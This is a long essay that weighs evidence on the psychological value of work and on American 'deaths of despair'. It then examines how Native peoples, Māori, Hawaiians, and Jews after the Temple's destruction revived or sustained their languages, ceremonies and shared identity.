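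The workers also had more money, averaging about €1,280 a month against €890 for those still waiting, so this result doesn't prove that work matters apart from income. Financial strain improved more than any other part of the index. Among the non-financial benefits, social recognition clearly rose and activity probably did. The changes in daily structure and common purpose were small enough to be chance, with only about twenty people answering in each group. Kasy and Lehner concede that they could not directly separate the effects of the job from those of the pay. They think an extra €390 a month is unlikely to explain effects this large, because cash payments alone have had little or no effect on well-being in other studies. The Cherokee casino payments had considerably larger effects, though mostly on children.

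*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, reports an experiment that separated the effect of having a job from the effect of its pay. The participants were 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The Rohingya are a Muslim people from Myanmar, which denies most of them citizenship, and hundreds of thousands fled to Bangladesh in 2017. The researchers gave some participants a weekly payment, others a simple job with the same pay, and a third group neither. Psychological well-being improved substantially more among those with the job than among those who only got the money, and two thirds of the workers said they would keep working for a while without pay. The experiment lasted only a couple of months, and people in a camp have unusually little else to do. Still, it is the strongest evidence that an occupation helps people apart from its wage, and it comes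 from people who had lost their homes and nearly all political control.

Both experiments involved people without work who could see others working, or who remembered a time when most people did. In the Austrian case, there were only a few dozen of them in a municipality where most adults had jobs, so a job let them rejoin their neighbours. Some of the recognition they gained may depend on their neighbours having jobs too.

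### Deaths of despair

The Marienthal study and the job guarantee provide little evidence about early death. The Marienthal doctor thought the adults' health had improved at first, because they no longer breathed the mill's dust. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton made death central to the discussion with *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans in the 21st century* (2015). Death rates in middle age had fallen for decades in every rich country, but among white Americans aged 45 to 54 they rose from 381.5 per 100,000 in 1999 to 415.4 in 2013.

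The death rate rose by 134 per 100,000 among white Americans aged 45–54 with no more than a high-school education, but fell by 57 among those with a university degree. If the whole group's death rate had kept falling as it did before 1998, about half a million fewer people would have died by 2013. Suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease accounted for most of the rise, and Case and Deaton later called deaths from these causes "deaths of despair". By their count, about 65,000 Americans of all ages died in these ways in 1995, and about 158,000 a year did by the late 2010s. Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach pointed out that part of the increase in the 45–54 group's death rate came from a slight rise in the group's average age. Even with this corrected, white Americans missed out on the large improvement seen in other rich countries.

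In *Mortality and Morbidity in the 21st Century* (2017) and the book *Deaths of Despair and the Future of Capitalism* (2020), Case and Deaton explain the deaths by a slow chain of events that started with work. From the 1970s on, a man who left school at eighteen was less and less likely to get a job like his father's, with rising pay, training and a union. Men with poor prospects were less likely to marry, and more of them had children with a partner and later separated, so many fathers lost touch with their children. Union halls closed and church attendance fell, so people had fewer others to rely on. More of them reported chronic pain and poor mental health, and more drank heavily or took drugs. Each generation was worse off in these ways than the previous one at the same age.

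Case and Deaton think people despair because they lose meaning, dignity and self-respect along with their marriages and communities. They do not think lack of money is the main cause of the rise in deaths. Black Americans had lower incomes that followed a similar path, and their death rates were falling over most of this period. Many Europeans had stagnant wages too, without the same rise in deaths. Case and Deaton's explanation is quite close to Lear's account of the Crow, although nobody banned the steelworkers' way of life.

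It is hard to test whether losing work leads to lost marriages and heavy drinking, because people who drink heavily also lose jobs and marriages. The evidence that job losses reduce marriage is fairly good. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *When Work Disappears* (2019) that where competition from imports destroyed men's factory jobs, fewer young adults married and more children lived in poor, single-parent households.

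### Trade, car plants and robots

Several researchers have tested whether losing industry causes deaths by looking for job losses that the local people did not bring about themselves.

*Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020), by Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, links competition from Chinese imports to overdose deaths and suicides in American counties. Until 2000, Congress decided every year whether to keep low tariffs on Chinese goods, so American firms knew that tariffs might jump. Congress then made the low rates permanent, and the industries that had faced the largest potential jump met much more competition. Pierce and Schott compared death rates before and after the change in counties that depended more or less on those industries. The annual overdose death rate rose by roughly two or three more deaths per 100,000 people in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one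 at the 25th. Suicide also rose in the more exposed counties, and the effects were largest among white men, who held a large share of the factory jobs.

Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues studied a more sudden loss in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality in the United States* (2020). They followed 112 counties, mostly in the South and Midwest, with many manufacturing jobs and a car-assembly plant within commuting distance in 1999. Of these counties, 29 later lost their plant. Five years after a closure, opioid deaths among working-age adults were 8.6 per 100,000 (about 85 percent) higher than if they had followed the trend in the other 83 counties. Among white men aged 18 to 34, the increase was about 20 per 100,000. Most of these men were too young to have worked at the plant for long. They had expected to work there or in a business around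 it, which fits the idea that people despair over a lost future as well as a lost job. But there were few closures, clustered in a few places, and illegal fentanyl was spreading unevenly across the same states towards the end of the period. If it reached the closure counties first, it would account for part of the difference.

In *Death by Robots?* (2022), Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Venkataramani studied how factory robots affected death rates. Because areas that install many robots may differ from others in many ways, they used the pace at which European factories in the same industries had adopted robots, which reflects the technology and not the condition of any American town. Between 1993 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers led to about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and about 4 more per 100,000 women of that age. They estimated that automation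 accounted for 12 percent of the rise in overdose deaths among working-age adults. The harm to middle-aged men was smaller in states with more generous unemployment benefits and health cover for the poor.

The last result matters because it means the same loss of work killed fewer people in some places than in others. Generous states provide several things at once, so the result doesn't show whether income, medical care or something less tangible protected people. These studies found that deaths rose after jobs were lost, but none of them measured despair. A man might start taking painkillers out of despair at losing his job, or because he lost his health insurance and couldn't get his back treated.

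### Drug supply or economic decline

The economist Christopher Ruhm thinks the deaths have much more to do with drugs than with despair. In *Drivers of the fatal drug epidemic* (2019), he compared changes in drug deaths across counties between 1999 and 2015 with changes in poverty, household income, house prices, unemployment and exposure to imports. Drug deaths rose more in counties that were declining, but most of this association disappeared when he adjusted for other differences between counties. He estimated that economic decline explained less than a tenth of the rise, and perhaps none. The people at greatest risk also changed as the drugs did. When doctors were prescribing opioid painkillers freely, deaths rose considerably among the middle-aged. After heroin and then fentanyl took over, they rose fastest among younger men. Despair could explain this pattern only if it had shifted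 between age groups at the same times as the drug market changed.

Case and Deaton replied that Ruhm had tested a theory they did not hold. They had written about a decline that built up over decades, and a county that lost its mills in 1980 may show no further decline after 1999 even if its people never recovered. They agree that drug companies did enormous harm, and describe the supply of opioids as fuel on an existing fire. But they also ask why the deaths were so concentrated among people without a degree, and why deaths from suicide and alcohol rose as well. Ruhm's account partly explains the concentration, because manual workers have more injuries and so had more prescriptions. It explains the rise in deaths from suicide and alcohol less well.

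The two sides differ less in their estimates than in their conclusions. O'Brien and colleagues attribute 12 percent of the rise in overdose deaths to robots, and Ruhm attributes less than 10 percent to economic decline in general, over a later period. By either estimate, most of the rise has another cause. The slower process that Case and Deaton describe could account for more, but it would be hard to measure by comparing counties.

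Recent figures support Ruhm's explanation of overdoses. Provisional counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show that overdose deaths fell by about 27 percent, from around 110,000 in 2023 to around 80,000 in 2024, although former factory towns did not recover their industry, marriages or churches in that time. Researchers still disagree about why deaths fell. The main proposed explanations are weaker or scarcer fentanyl, wider use of the drug naloxone to reverse overdoses, better access to treatment, and the earlier deaths of many of those most at risk. Suicides stayed close to 49,000 a year. If one underlying despair drove all three kinds of death, the numbers should rise and fall together more closely than this. It seems likely that lost industry made some people more willing to take dangerous drugs, and that the drugs on sale determined how many of them died.

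### The deaths the first account left out

Case and Deaton compared white Americans with Black and Hispanic Americans and with people in other rich countries, but left out American Indians and Alaska Natives. In *Deaths of despair and Indigenous data genocide*, Friedman, Hansen and Gone (2023) used the same public records and added both groups.

| Deaths per 100,000 people aged 45–54 | White Americans | Native Americans |
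|---|---|---|
| All causes, 1999 | 381.5 | 481.6 |
| All causes, 2013 | 415.4 | 622.7 |
| Suicide, overdose and alcoholic liver disease, 2013 | 72.2 | 126.9 |

Midlife death rates among Native Americans started higher than those among white Americans and rose by 29 percent, more than three times the white increase. Native Americans also had a higher rate of deaths of despair in every year from 1999 on, and by 2020 it was about double the white rate. The true rates are probably higher, because death certificates often record Native people as another race. In some settings, this leaves 30 percent or more of Native deaths out of the count. Joseph Gone, the Gros Ventre psychologist, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that the whole story about white Americans had "depended on the invisibility" of Indigenous people in the data.

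The omission matters for the theory as well as for fairness. Many readers took the rise in white deaths to mean that white workers were suffering a new loss of status that other Americans had been spared. Native peoples had lost far more, much earlier, and were dying of the same three causes at higher rates. This could support Case and Deaton's general idea that people die when their work, families and communities fall apart. But few reservations ever had many factories, so it is hard to reconcile with any version of the idea in which the decline began when the factories closed.

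The causes of death also differ. In 2020, the midlife death rate from alcoholic liver disease was more than five times as high among Native Americans as among white Americans. The overdose rate was about a third higher, and the suicide rate was about the same, unlike in Canada, where youth suicide rates differ widely between First Nations people and others. So most of the excess comes from one disease, which takes years of heavy drinking to develop and which doctors can often slow if they see the patient early. Friedman and colleagues blame centuries of dispossession and a chronically underfunded Indian Health Service, and call for funding for housing, jobs and treatment programmes that tribes control. Their figures don't measure how much each of these would help, but they show that combining three causes as "deaths of despair" can hide which one contributes most.

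## How peoples have revived languages and ceremonies

Alcohol was already killing many Native Americans two centuries ago, and at least one people, the Seneca, brought it under some control. The Seneca, an Iroquois nation in western New York, had mostly sided with Britain in the American Revolution, and by 1797 they had lost nearly all their land. Lappas describes the poverty, disease and violence on their remaining reservations, where people also quarrelled over Christianity and whether to sell their land and move west. In 1799 Handsome Lake, a sick man in his sixties who drank heavily, began to have visions. Within a few years, Quakers living nearby reported that much of the drinking had stopped. The anthropologist Anthony Wallace used this case, among others, to build a general theory of how societies recover.

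### Wallace's stages among the Seneca

In *Revitalization Movements*, Wallace (1956) defined a revitalization movement as a deliberate, organized effort by members of a society to build a more satisfying culture. He thought that all such movements go through the same five overlapping stages unless something stops them.

A society starts from a steady state, in which no large group is unhappy enough to want radical change. A period of individual stress follows, as more and more people find that they can't get what they need in the usual ways. In his later encyclopedia entry, *Nativism And Revivalism*, Wallace adds that hardship alone does not start a movement, since extreme hardship may only make people apathetic. They must also be able to picture a better life, either in their own past or among their neighbours, and for most people that life includes self-respect as well as comfort. Seneca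 men had lost their hunting grounds and their importance in war, and could remember having both.

In the stage of cultural distortion, so many people turn to drink, violence or corruption that these become normal. The Seneca also accused one another of witchcraft.

The fourth stage is revitalization, and it starts with one person. Wallace called a person's mental picture of the world and how to get along in it a "mazeway", and he thought a prophet's mazeway reorganizes suddenly under stress. On 15 June 1799 Handsome Lake collapsed outside his daughter's house. According to Lex, in *Neurological Bases of Revitalization Movements*, his relatives were preparing his body for burial when he revived after about two hours. He said messengers from the Creator had spoken to him. The four evils they named, according to Daily Kos, were whisky, witchcraft, love medicine, and medicine that caused abortion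 or sterility. Two months later he had a seven-hour vision of heaven and the punishment of wrongdoers, in which he met Jesus and George Washington. Wallace blamed the first trance on guilt, grief, anxiety and alcohol. The anthropologist Ward Goodenough, whom Lex cites, compared such visions to the moment a scientist sees a pattern in the data, but with much stronger feelings.

The prophet turns his vision into a code that sets out what is wrong with the present culture, what a better one would be like, and how to get there. Plenty Coups's dream, in Lear's account, was very different, because it gave him a way to behave but no picture of the life this would lead to.

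The prophet then has to preach the code, gather followers and adapt it to win over opponents. Handsome Lake had to adapt his a good deal. Early on, the Quaker Joel Swayne recorded him saying that people should keep their old clothes and customs and not grow wheat or corn to sell to each other, because the Great Spirit would send them plenty of game. The movement later accepted ploughs and livestock. Handsome Lake also wanted husbands to run their families, although the Seneca trace descent through the mother and women grew most of the food. The historian Matthew Dennis says in BackStory's *All Together Now* that the women pushed back and the teaching became much less patriarchal.

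If enough people accept the code, they change how they live. In the next stage, which Wallace calls routinization, the movement's leaders give up control of everyday life and keep only the doctrine and ritual. Handsome Lake died in 1815, and preachers still recite his code in Iroquois longhouses. The last stage is a new steady state, which Wallace says will almost certainly differ from the old one, even if the movement set out to restore the past.

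Handsome Lake also told his people to sell no more land. Dennis believes the Seneca kept their reservations because of this revival, or that they would have needed something like it to do so. This may give him too much credit, since the Seneca sold more land in 1826 and a treaty of 1838 would have removed them from New York. Quakers then helped them recover two reservations in 1842. The McNeil Center for Early American Studies' *Seneca Possessed*, which summarizes Dennis's book, mentions luck and "unusual Quakers" as well as Handsome Lake. The revival also led to killings, through Handsome Lake's campaign against witchcraft.

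Wallace's stages describe a successful movement better than they predict one. He admits that the timing and content of a movement depend heavily on who the prophet happens to be. If a movement fails, he can say it stopped at an earlier stage, so it is hard to think of a case that would prove him wrong.

### The Ghost Dance

The Ghost Dance of 1890 is the most famous movement that seems to have failed. According to Wallace's encyclopedia entry, its followers believed that if they danced and gave up white customs, an upheaval would destroy the whites and bring back the Indian dead. Interest faded after the massacre at Wounded Knee, as the new world they expected did not arrive. Lear takes a similar view of the movement, using it as his example of wishful thinking.

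The prophet Wovoka, also called Jack Wilson, was a Northern Paiute from Nevada. Kehoe (1986), in *Revitalization Movements and the Hope of Peace*, describes how ranchers took over his people's valley in 1859, around the time he was born. Their cattle trampled the grass whose bulbs the Paiute ate, and their dams killed the fish. Wilson grew up working for wages on a ranch. During a solar eclipse on New Year's Day 1889, while ill with fever, he had a vision of heaven and came back with instructions to love one another, work, not lie or steal, and live in peace with the whites. He taught that people who obeyed and danced for five days at a time would be reunited with the dead. He spread this message by post, and visitors came by train to hear it.

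The Lakota understood Wilson's message differently, because they wanted power more than a new moral code. Kehoe points out that in 1890 they were hungry and had just lost a large part of their land, and that they had beaten the army at the Little Bighorn fourteen years earlier. Some came to believe that special shirts would stop bullets, an idea Wilson rejected. McEnroe (2023) observes that such stories fascinated colonizers partly because they made the colonizers look superior. Soldiers killed at least 153 people at Wounded Knee.

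Most accounts wrongly present the Ghost Dance as a failed attempt to return to the past, according to UC Davis' summary of the historian Louis Warren's book *God's Red Son*. Warren argues that its followers wanted to do well in modern America through wage work, farming and schooling, and that the religion lasted for decades after the Wounded Knee massacre. In *We Shall Live Again* (1986), the Cherokee sociologist Russell Thornton had earlier looked at the collapse of Native populations and saw the dances as a deliberate effort to rebuild them by bringing back the dead. He thought taking part helped some small peoples stay distinct while their numbers recovered.

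The followers were wrong that the dead would return, but a religion can make a false prediction and still give people a good reason to work. Warren's reading is persuasive for Nevada and for the peoples who kept dancing into the twentieth century. It is less persuasive for the Lakota in the winter of 1890, because drought had ruined their farms and they had little prospect of doing well at anything.

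The Ghost Dance also gave the Pawnee a way to revive old ceremonies. A Pawnee could properly perform a ceremony only after learning it from someone who had the right to it, and many of those people had died without teaching anyone. The anthropologist Alexander Lesser reported in *The Pawnee Ghost Dance Hand Game* (1933) that dancers in a trance had visions of dead relatives showing them how to perform the rites. These visions gave them the authority to perform the rites again, using whatever the living still remembered.

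### A Sun Dance from the Shoshone

The Crow solved the same problem by turning to a neighbouring people. They had stopped holding their own Sun Dance around 1875, or in 1892 according to the caption of a photograph by Roahen (1941), in *Dancers*. Lear's argument partly depends on this dance, which was a prayer for revenge. The archive of Little Big Horn College, the Crow tribal college, also describes it as held only when someone who had lost a relative in battle asked for it.

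In 1941 William Big Day and other Crow held a Sun Dance at Pryor, where Plenty Coups had lived. John Truhujo, a Shoshone leader from Wyoming, directed it. The Crow and Shoshone had fought beside each other in 1876, but before that they had been enemies. Little Big Horn College's *The Shoshone Dance and its Attendant Ceremonies* records a war in which each people wiped out one of the other's villages. The Shoshone form of the dance was mainly for healing, and Crow families soon used it to pray for men serving in the Second World War.

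The Crow brought in a Sun Dance that had a living teacher and a purpose they could still use, rather than recovering the purpose of their old one. The National Cowboy Museum's *The Shoshoni-Crow Sun Dance*, which summarizes Fred Voget's forty years of fieldwork, describes how they reconciled the ceremony with Christianity and the peyote religion, and how it helped renew a sense of being Crow. The army had stopped Sword Bearer's raiders for doing what their fathers did, but in 1941 nobody had a reason to send soldiers against a healing ceremony.

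### Three languages

Reviving a language takes longer than reviving a ceremony, because children must learn the language well enough to use it every day. The revivals of Māori, Hawaiian and Myaamia started with very different resources.

| | Māori | Hawaiian | Myaamia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low point | 1970s: few children learning it at home | Early 1980s: fewer than 35 fluent children outside the Niʻihau community | Early 1960s: last speakers died |
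| Sources | Many older speakers | Older speakers, recordings and newspapers | Missionary dictionaries, linguists' notes and family word lists |
| First organized programme | Preschools, 1982 | Preschool, 1984 | Research project, 2001 |
| Law | Official language, 1987 | Official language, 1978; legal for teaching in public schools, 1986 | No special law, but the tribe has its own government |
| Recent figures | 213,849 speakers (2023) | 2,602 pupils in state education department schools (2025–26) | Many learners, few fluent speakers |

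Māori had many potential teachers of their language, but most were middle-aged or older. In 1982 communities began opening preschools called kōhanga reo, or "language nests", where older people spoke only Māori to small children. Many of the preschools met on meeting grounds that Māori still owned. Māori-language primary schools, kura kaupapa, followed in 1985. A former chair of the language commission stresses in Waatea News' *15% reo speaker rise done over generations* (2024) that the Māori community itself started both, though the government's Department of Māori Affairs supported the first preschools. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims under the treaty of 1840, found that the Crown had a duty to protect the language, and Parliament made Māori an official language the next year.

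The number of people who said in the census that they could hold a conversation in Māori rose by 15 percent between 2018 and 2023, from 185,955 to 213,849. Education Counts' *Māori language in schooling* reports that 20,511 pupils had more than half their lessons in Māori in 2018. The rolls in Figure.NZ's *School students learning Te Reo Māori in New Zealand* add up to 28,322 such pupils in July 2025, a rise of 38 percent.

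The census figures give little indication of how well people speak. Lane (2023), in *First and second language speakers in the revitalisation of te reo Māori*, points out that they also don't separate people who grew up with the language from people who learned it later. The Māori population has also grown quickly, and a data specialist quoted by RNZ (2024) warned that the census had changed its methods. Stats NZ's *More Than 1 In 6 Māori People Speak Te Reo Māori* reports that in a 2018 survey, only just over one in six Māori adults could speak the language at least fairly well. *State of Te Reo Māori* finds that many people who support the language do not learn or use it, and that schools teaching in Māori have trouble keeping their pupils. People seem to need other speakers around them to keep using the language. BERL's *Mapping Te Reo* (2025), a study of the Ngāi Tahu tribe, found that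 contact with other speakers, particularly at home and in informal settings, strongly influenced whether people took up the language.

Hawaiian was in more danger. In 1896 the government that had overthrown the monarchy made English the language of instruction in schools, and most families eventually stopped speaking Hawaiian to their children. The main exception was the community from Niʻihau, a small, privately owned island that few outsiders can visit. In HI Now's *ʻAha Pūnana Leo Champions Hawaiian Language Education for Future Generations* (2026), which his organization sponsored, Larry Kimura recalls that he began recording native speakers before any organization existed to do it. According to the Hawaiʻi State Department of Education, university students of Hawaiian came across the Māori preschools in the early 1980s and copied them. They opened their first, on Kauaʻi, in 1984, two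 years before the legislature allowed public schools to teach in Hawaiian.

Hawaii started two kindergarten classes taught in Hawaiian in 1987. At first the teachers were mostly the pupils' parents, according to Ka Wai Ola's *Parent Advocacy Results in New Kaiapuni Class at Kapolei*. Oyadomari-Chun (2026), in *Progress Report on Kaiapuni Strategic Implementation Plan*, counts 2,602 pupils in 26 schools run by the state education department. Seven charter schools also teach in Hawaiian, and Ka Wai Ola's *From Speaker to Teacher* estimates that 4,423 children, including preschoolers, now learn in the language. A teacher on Maui says in The Maui News' *Report shows use of Hawaiian language growing at home* (2025) that some of the first pupils have enrolled their own children and that a growing number of pupils speak Hawaiian at home.

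The main shortage in Hawaiian-language schools is now teachers. Civil Beat's *Hawaiian Language Schools Grow As DOE Shrinks. There's One Big Problem* (2026) reports that the schools will need 165 more teachers over the next decade, not counting replacements for those who retire. The two university campuses that train them produced 12 last year. Money is also a problem. Most public schools receive funds according to enrolment, but the Hawaiian programme depends on a separate grant, which was $3.1 million a year when Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) reported on it.

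The United States moved many of the Myaamia, or Miami, twice in the nineteenth century, from Indiana to Kansas and then to what is now Oklahoma, so they no longer had a single place where they lived together and spoke their language. The last speakers died by the early 1960s, but French missionaries had compiled dictionaries around 1700, and later linguists had taken notes. In the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Family, Tribe, and Revitalization Myaamia Language*, Daryl Baldwin recalls finding typed word lists among his grandfather's belongings. He learned what he could from these and from the work of the linguist David Costa, and he and his wife raised their children with the language.

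In 2001 the tribe and Miami University in Ohio set up a joint project, now the Myaamia Center, which marked its twenty-fifth year in April (Miami University, 2026). The center has produced an online dictionary, children's materials and a school curriculum. That is more than many linguists thought possible for a language without speakers, though the tribe is still some way from having a community in which children pick up Myaamia from their neighbours.

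### What revival has done for people

The best figures on the benefits of revival come from Myaamia students at Miami University, who take six semesters of classes on the tribe's language, culture, history and present-day affairs. Their graduation rate began to rise after the programme started and is more than double the national average for Native American students, according to The EDU Ledger's *Reclaiming Heritage Pays Off for Miami University's Native American Students*. Their entrance test scores did not predict who graduated, which suggests that better-prepared applicants do not explain the higher rate.

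However, the programme teaches few students at a time, and they were not randomly selected. It also gives them friends, staff who know them and a tribe that takes an interest in their progress. A students' club unrelated to the language might provide some of the same benefits. The national average is also a poor comparison because it includes colleges where graduation rates are much lower for all students.

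In New Zealand, Te Māngai Pāho's *Economic value of te reo Māori* (2026) links proficiency in Māori to work and income. But two Māori broadcasting bodies commissioned the research, and the link may not be causal, since people who do well at school may be more likely both to become fluent and to earn more. The evidence on health is weaker still. The Language Conservancy's *Reviving a Lost Indigenous Language* cites low youth suicide rates in British Columbian communities where most people speak their language, but those communities had kept their languages rather than revived them.

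### Are revived traditions inventions?

The historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger gave sceptics their best-known phrase with *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), a collection of essays on customs that seem ancient but are recent. In one chapter, Hugh Trevor-Roper argues that Scottish clan tartans are largely a product of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Hobsbawm distinguished such inventions from living custom, which changes all the time without anyone reviving it. On this view, the need for a revival is a sign that the original has gone.

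Allan Hanson applied the idea to New Zealand in *The Making of the Maori* (1989). He called traditional culture "more an invention constructed for contemporary purposes than a stable heritage". Around 1900, for instance, European scholars combined different tribal accounts into a single story in which a great fleet of canoes settled New Zealand in about 1350. Many Māori later adopted this story. Many Māori were furious when newspapers reported that an American expert thought their culture was invented. Hanson replied that he had not meant the culture was fake, because he thought all cultures develop this way.

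If he is right about all cultures, the word "invention" does not distinguish Māori culture from any other. But it is an unfortunate word for a people trying to recover land and rights, because courts may ask whether their traditions are continuous. In 2002 the High Court of Australia rejected a land claim by the Yorta Yorta people. A judge had found that their ancestors stopped observing traditional law in the nineteenth century, and reviving it later did not make the claim valid.

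The usual reply is that the people who hold a tradition decide what counts as part of it. This is convincing for practices, but not for historical facts. The Crow know that their Sun Dance came from the Shoshone, and followers of Handsome Lake know that his code dates from 1799, so neither group is deceived about its past. A Crow leader likewise had the authority to tell Nina Sanders that she had counted coups. But agreement among Māori cannot settle whether a single fleet arrived in New Zealand in 1350.

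The holders of a tradition also disagree with each other, as Seneca women did with their prophet. In Pihirau's *Ka rere atu te au, ka rere mai te tai*, the Māori art historian Rangihīroa Panoho contrasts a culture's readiness to change with the protection and repetition of orthodox forms, which he associates with the politician Sir Āpirana Ngata. Such disagreement is a good sign for a tradition, because people seldom argue about how to carry on something they have given up.

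### Whether political power came first

People usually began these revivals before they had regained much political power, and later needed government help to expand them. Māori opened preschools five years before their language became official, and the schools grew much larger once the state paid for them. Hawaiian is a mixed case because the state constitution had recognized the language in 1978, but teaching in Hawaiian was still illegal in public schools when the first preschool opened. Baldwin began learning Myaamia at home, and the tribe's government, with a university's support, later made his work available to everyone else.

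For the Crow, political change came before the revival of the sun dance. The federal government banned sun dances in the 1880s and lifted its restrictions on Native religion in 1934. That year Robert Yellowtail became the first Crow to run the reservation as its superintendent, and he supported the dance in 1941. Politically, the Crow mainly needed nobody to stop them, which is much less than sovereignty but more than the Lakota had in 1890.

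Native Hawaiians have come closest to rebuilding part of a shared life under someone else's rule. Unlike the Miami or the Crow, they have no federally recognized government, and they are a minority in the state that pays for their schools. But they can vote and lobby, and many of their neighbours sympathize with them. The Seneca of 1799 could not vote and had few sympathizers apart from the Quakers. Their councils could still refuse to sell land, and Handsome Lake told them to do so.

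## Keeping a people together without a state

Before the Crow elders asked Lear how the Jews had survived, they asked who his own people were. When he said he was Jewish, one of them asked why Jews never fight among themselves when the Crow always do. Lear told the University of Notre Dame that it did not look that way to him. The Dalai Lama asked much the same question about survival when a group of rabbis and Jewish scholars visited him in 1990 in Dharamsala, his home in exile in northern India. Rodger Kamenetz, a poet who travelled with the group, described the meeting in *The Jew in the Lotus* (1994).

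The usual answer starts in 70 CE, when a Roman army put down a revolt in Judea and destroyed Jerusalem and its Temple.

### What replaced the Temple

Jews had sacrificed animals at the Temple to atone for their sins, and after the Romans destroyed it in 70 CE they had nowhere to do so. The priests lost their occupation as completely as Crow warriors later lost theirs. *Judaism from the Destruction of Jerusalem* (Levine, 1993) retells a story about people who gave up meat and wine because priests could no longer offer either on the altar. Rabbi Joshua told them that by that reasoning they should also give up bread, fruit and water, since the Temple had used those too, and they had no reply. He advised them to mourn in moderation, for example by plastering a house but leaving a small patch bare in memory of Jerusalem.

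The rabbis found substitutes for sacrifice that didn't need a temple. Yohanan ben Zakkai, the first leader of the sages who gathered at Yavneh, reportedly taught that acts of kindness atone as sacrifices once did. Prayers followed the daily schedule of the offerings. The rabbis also kept working out the rules of sacrifice in great detail, and according to a passage in the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, studying the law of an offering is equivalent to making one. The Crow kept reciting old coups when nobody could earn new ones, but they did not claim that reciting a coup was equivalent to earning one.

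Jews could keep the law wherever they lived. It covered food, the Sabbath, marriage, debts and damages, so even without a king or a working priesthood, a Jew in Baghdad or Kraków could tell whether he was living well. A full public service needed ten men but no particular building.

A shared calendar kept scattered communities doing the same things at the same time. They fasted on the ninth of the month of Av to mourn the Temple and retold the escape from Egypt at Passover. This worked only if everyone agreed on the dates. The rabbis all accepted the law, but they fought bitterly over how to follow it. When Rabbi Joshua disagreed with Yohanan's successor, Gamaliel II, about the date of the Day of Atonement, Gamaliel ordered him to appear with his staff and money on the day Joshua thought was the fast, when the law forbids carrying them. After a later quarrel, the other sages removed Gamaliel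 from office until he apologized.

Jews prayed to return to Jerusalem and rebuild it, though many rabbis discouraged them from trying to bring this about themselves. A saying attributed to Yohanan advises anyone who is planting when the Messiah arrives to finish planting first. A second revolt, from 132 to 135, ended in a terrible defeat and gave later generations another reason for patience.

| Before 70 | What took its place | Whom tradition or Levine credits |
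|---|---|---|
| A ram's horn blown in the Temple, even when the New Year fell on a Sabbath | Blown on such a Sabbath wherever there was a court | Yohanan, after 70 |
| Palm branches carried for seven days in the Temple and one day elsewhere | Seven days everywhere | Yohanan, after 70 |
| Daily sacrifices | Daily prayer as a duty for all | Yavneh under Gamaliel, about 90–115 |
| A Passover lamb eaten in Jerusalem | A ritual meal at home | Yavneh under Gamaliel |
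| A Temple ceremony on the Day of Atonement | A fast and communal prayers | Yavneh under Gamaliel |

### How much of this happened at Yavneh

In the best-known version of the story, Yohanan has himself smuggled out of besieged Jerusalem in a coffin, wins a Roman general's permission to teach at Yavneh, and saves Judaism. The coffin story comes from the Babylonian Talmud, completed about five hundred years later, and My Jewish Learning's *Judaism after the Temple* calls its truth questionable. The rulings about the horn and the palm branch are in the Mishnah, a law code of about 200 CE. Posen Library's *A Change in Ritual* cautions that even the Mishnah's accounts of what people did in Temple times are not necessarily reliable.

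Levine accepts that there was a centre at Yavneh but thinks Yohanan played a modest part in it. He is traditionally credited with only nine rulings, none of them about daily prayer or the community's economic troubles, and few sages seem to have joined him. Most of the larger changes came a generation later.

Other historians doubt that the rabbis had much influence in this period. The Forward's *Is Modern Rabbinic Judaism Based On A Myth?*, an opinion piece that summarizes their work, cites the papers of Babatha, a Jewish woman who lived near the Dead Sea in the second century. They show Jews taking legal disputes to the Roman governor rather than to rabbis. The large rabbinic academies appeared only around 450, and the rabbis became widely influential mostly after the seventh century. If so, the new way of life took at least six hundred years to spread widely, and nobody in the year 100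 could have known that it would.

The disaster was also less complete than the story makes it. Most Jews already lived outside Judea, many of them in cities with synagogues, and Levine notes that the war left most Jewish towns in Galilee standing. A Jewish merchant in Alexandria lost a place of pilgrimage and had to pay a humiliating new tax to the temple of Jupiter in Rome, but he kept his trade, his Sabbath and his neighbours. Jews had practised living without the Temple for centuries before it was destroyed, whereas the Crow lost their food, their honours and most of their ceremonies within a few years, with no experience of living as Crow in any other way.

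### A people that wrote little history

The historian Yosef Hayim Yerushalmi thought that memory helped keep the Jews together. In his 1982 book, excerpted in Posen Library's *Zakhor*, he counts 169 appearances of the Hebrew verb "to remember" in the Bible, usually with God or Israel as its subject. Yet he noticed that Jews produced very little history for nearly fifteen hundred years after Josephus, who wrote about the revolt of 66–74.

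According to *Historiography and Collective Memory*, an article on the book and its critics, Yerushalmi explains this by the rabbis' reading of the Bible as the pattern for all later events. In their view, a new massacre repeated old ones and had the same cause, the people's sins, so a community was more likely to compose a penitential prayer about it than a chronicle. The prayer preserved the event's meaning but few of its details. This changed only after Spain expelled its Jews in 1492, when a number of Jewish writers tried to explain the disaster in historical works, though even they kept much of the older framework.

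A reader who had only these communities' own books might conclude that nothing happened to them for centuries. This resembles Plenty Coups's remark, but the reason is almost the opposite. On Lear's reading, the Crow no longer had a story into which new events could fit. The rabbis saw little need to write new events down because their story already had a place for any event. So a people can stop recording its history without losing its sense of who it is.

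A people can also be said to have no history when it has no say in what happens to it. In Haim Hazaz's story *The Sermon*, published in Palestine in 1942, a stonemason called Yudka tells his comrades in a Jewish militia that he objects to Jewish history because, as quoted in an essay in Sapir, "we never made our own history, the Gentiles always made it for us." He would tell schoolchildren that their people had had no history since the exile, and send them out to play. He complains that his ancestors didn't decide the course of their own lives, not that their lives lacked meaning. He thinks their hope of a Messiah made this worse, because waiting for a miracle gave them an excuse not to act.

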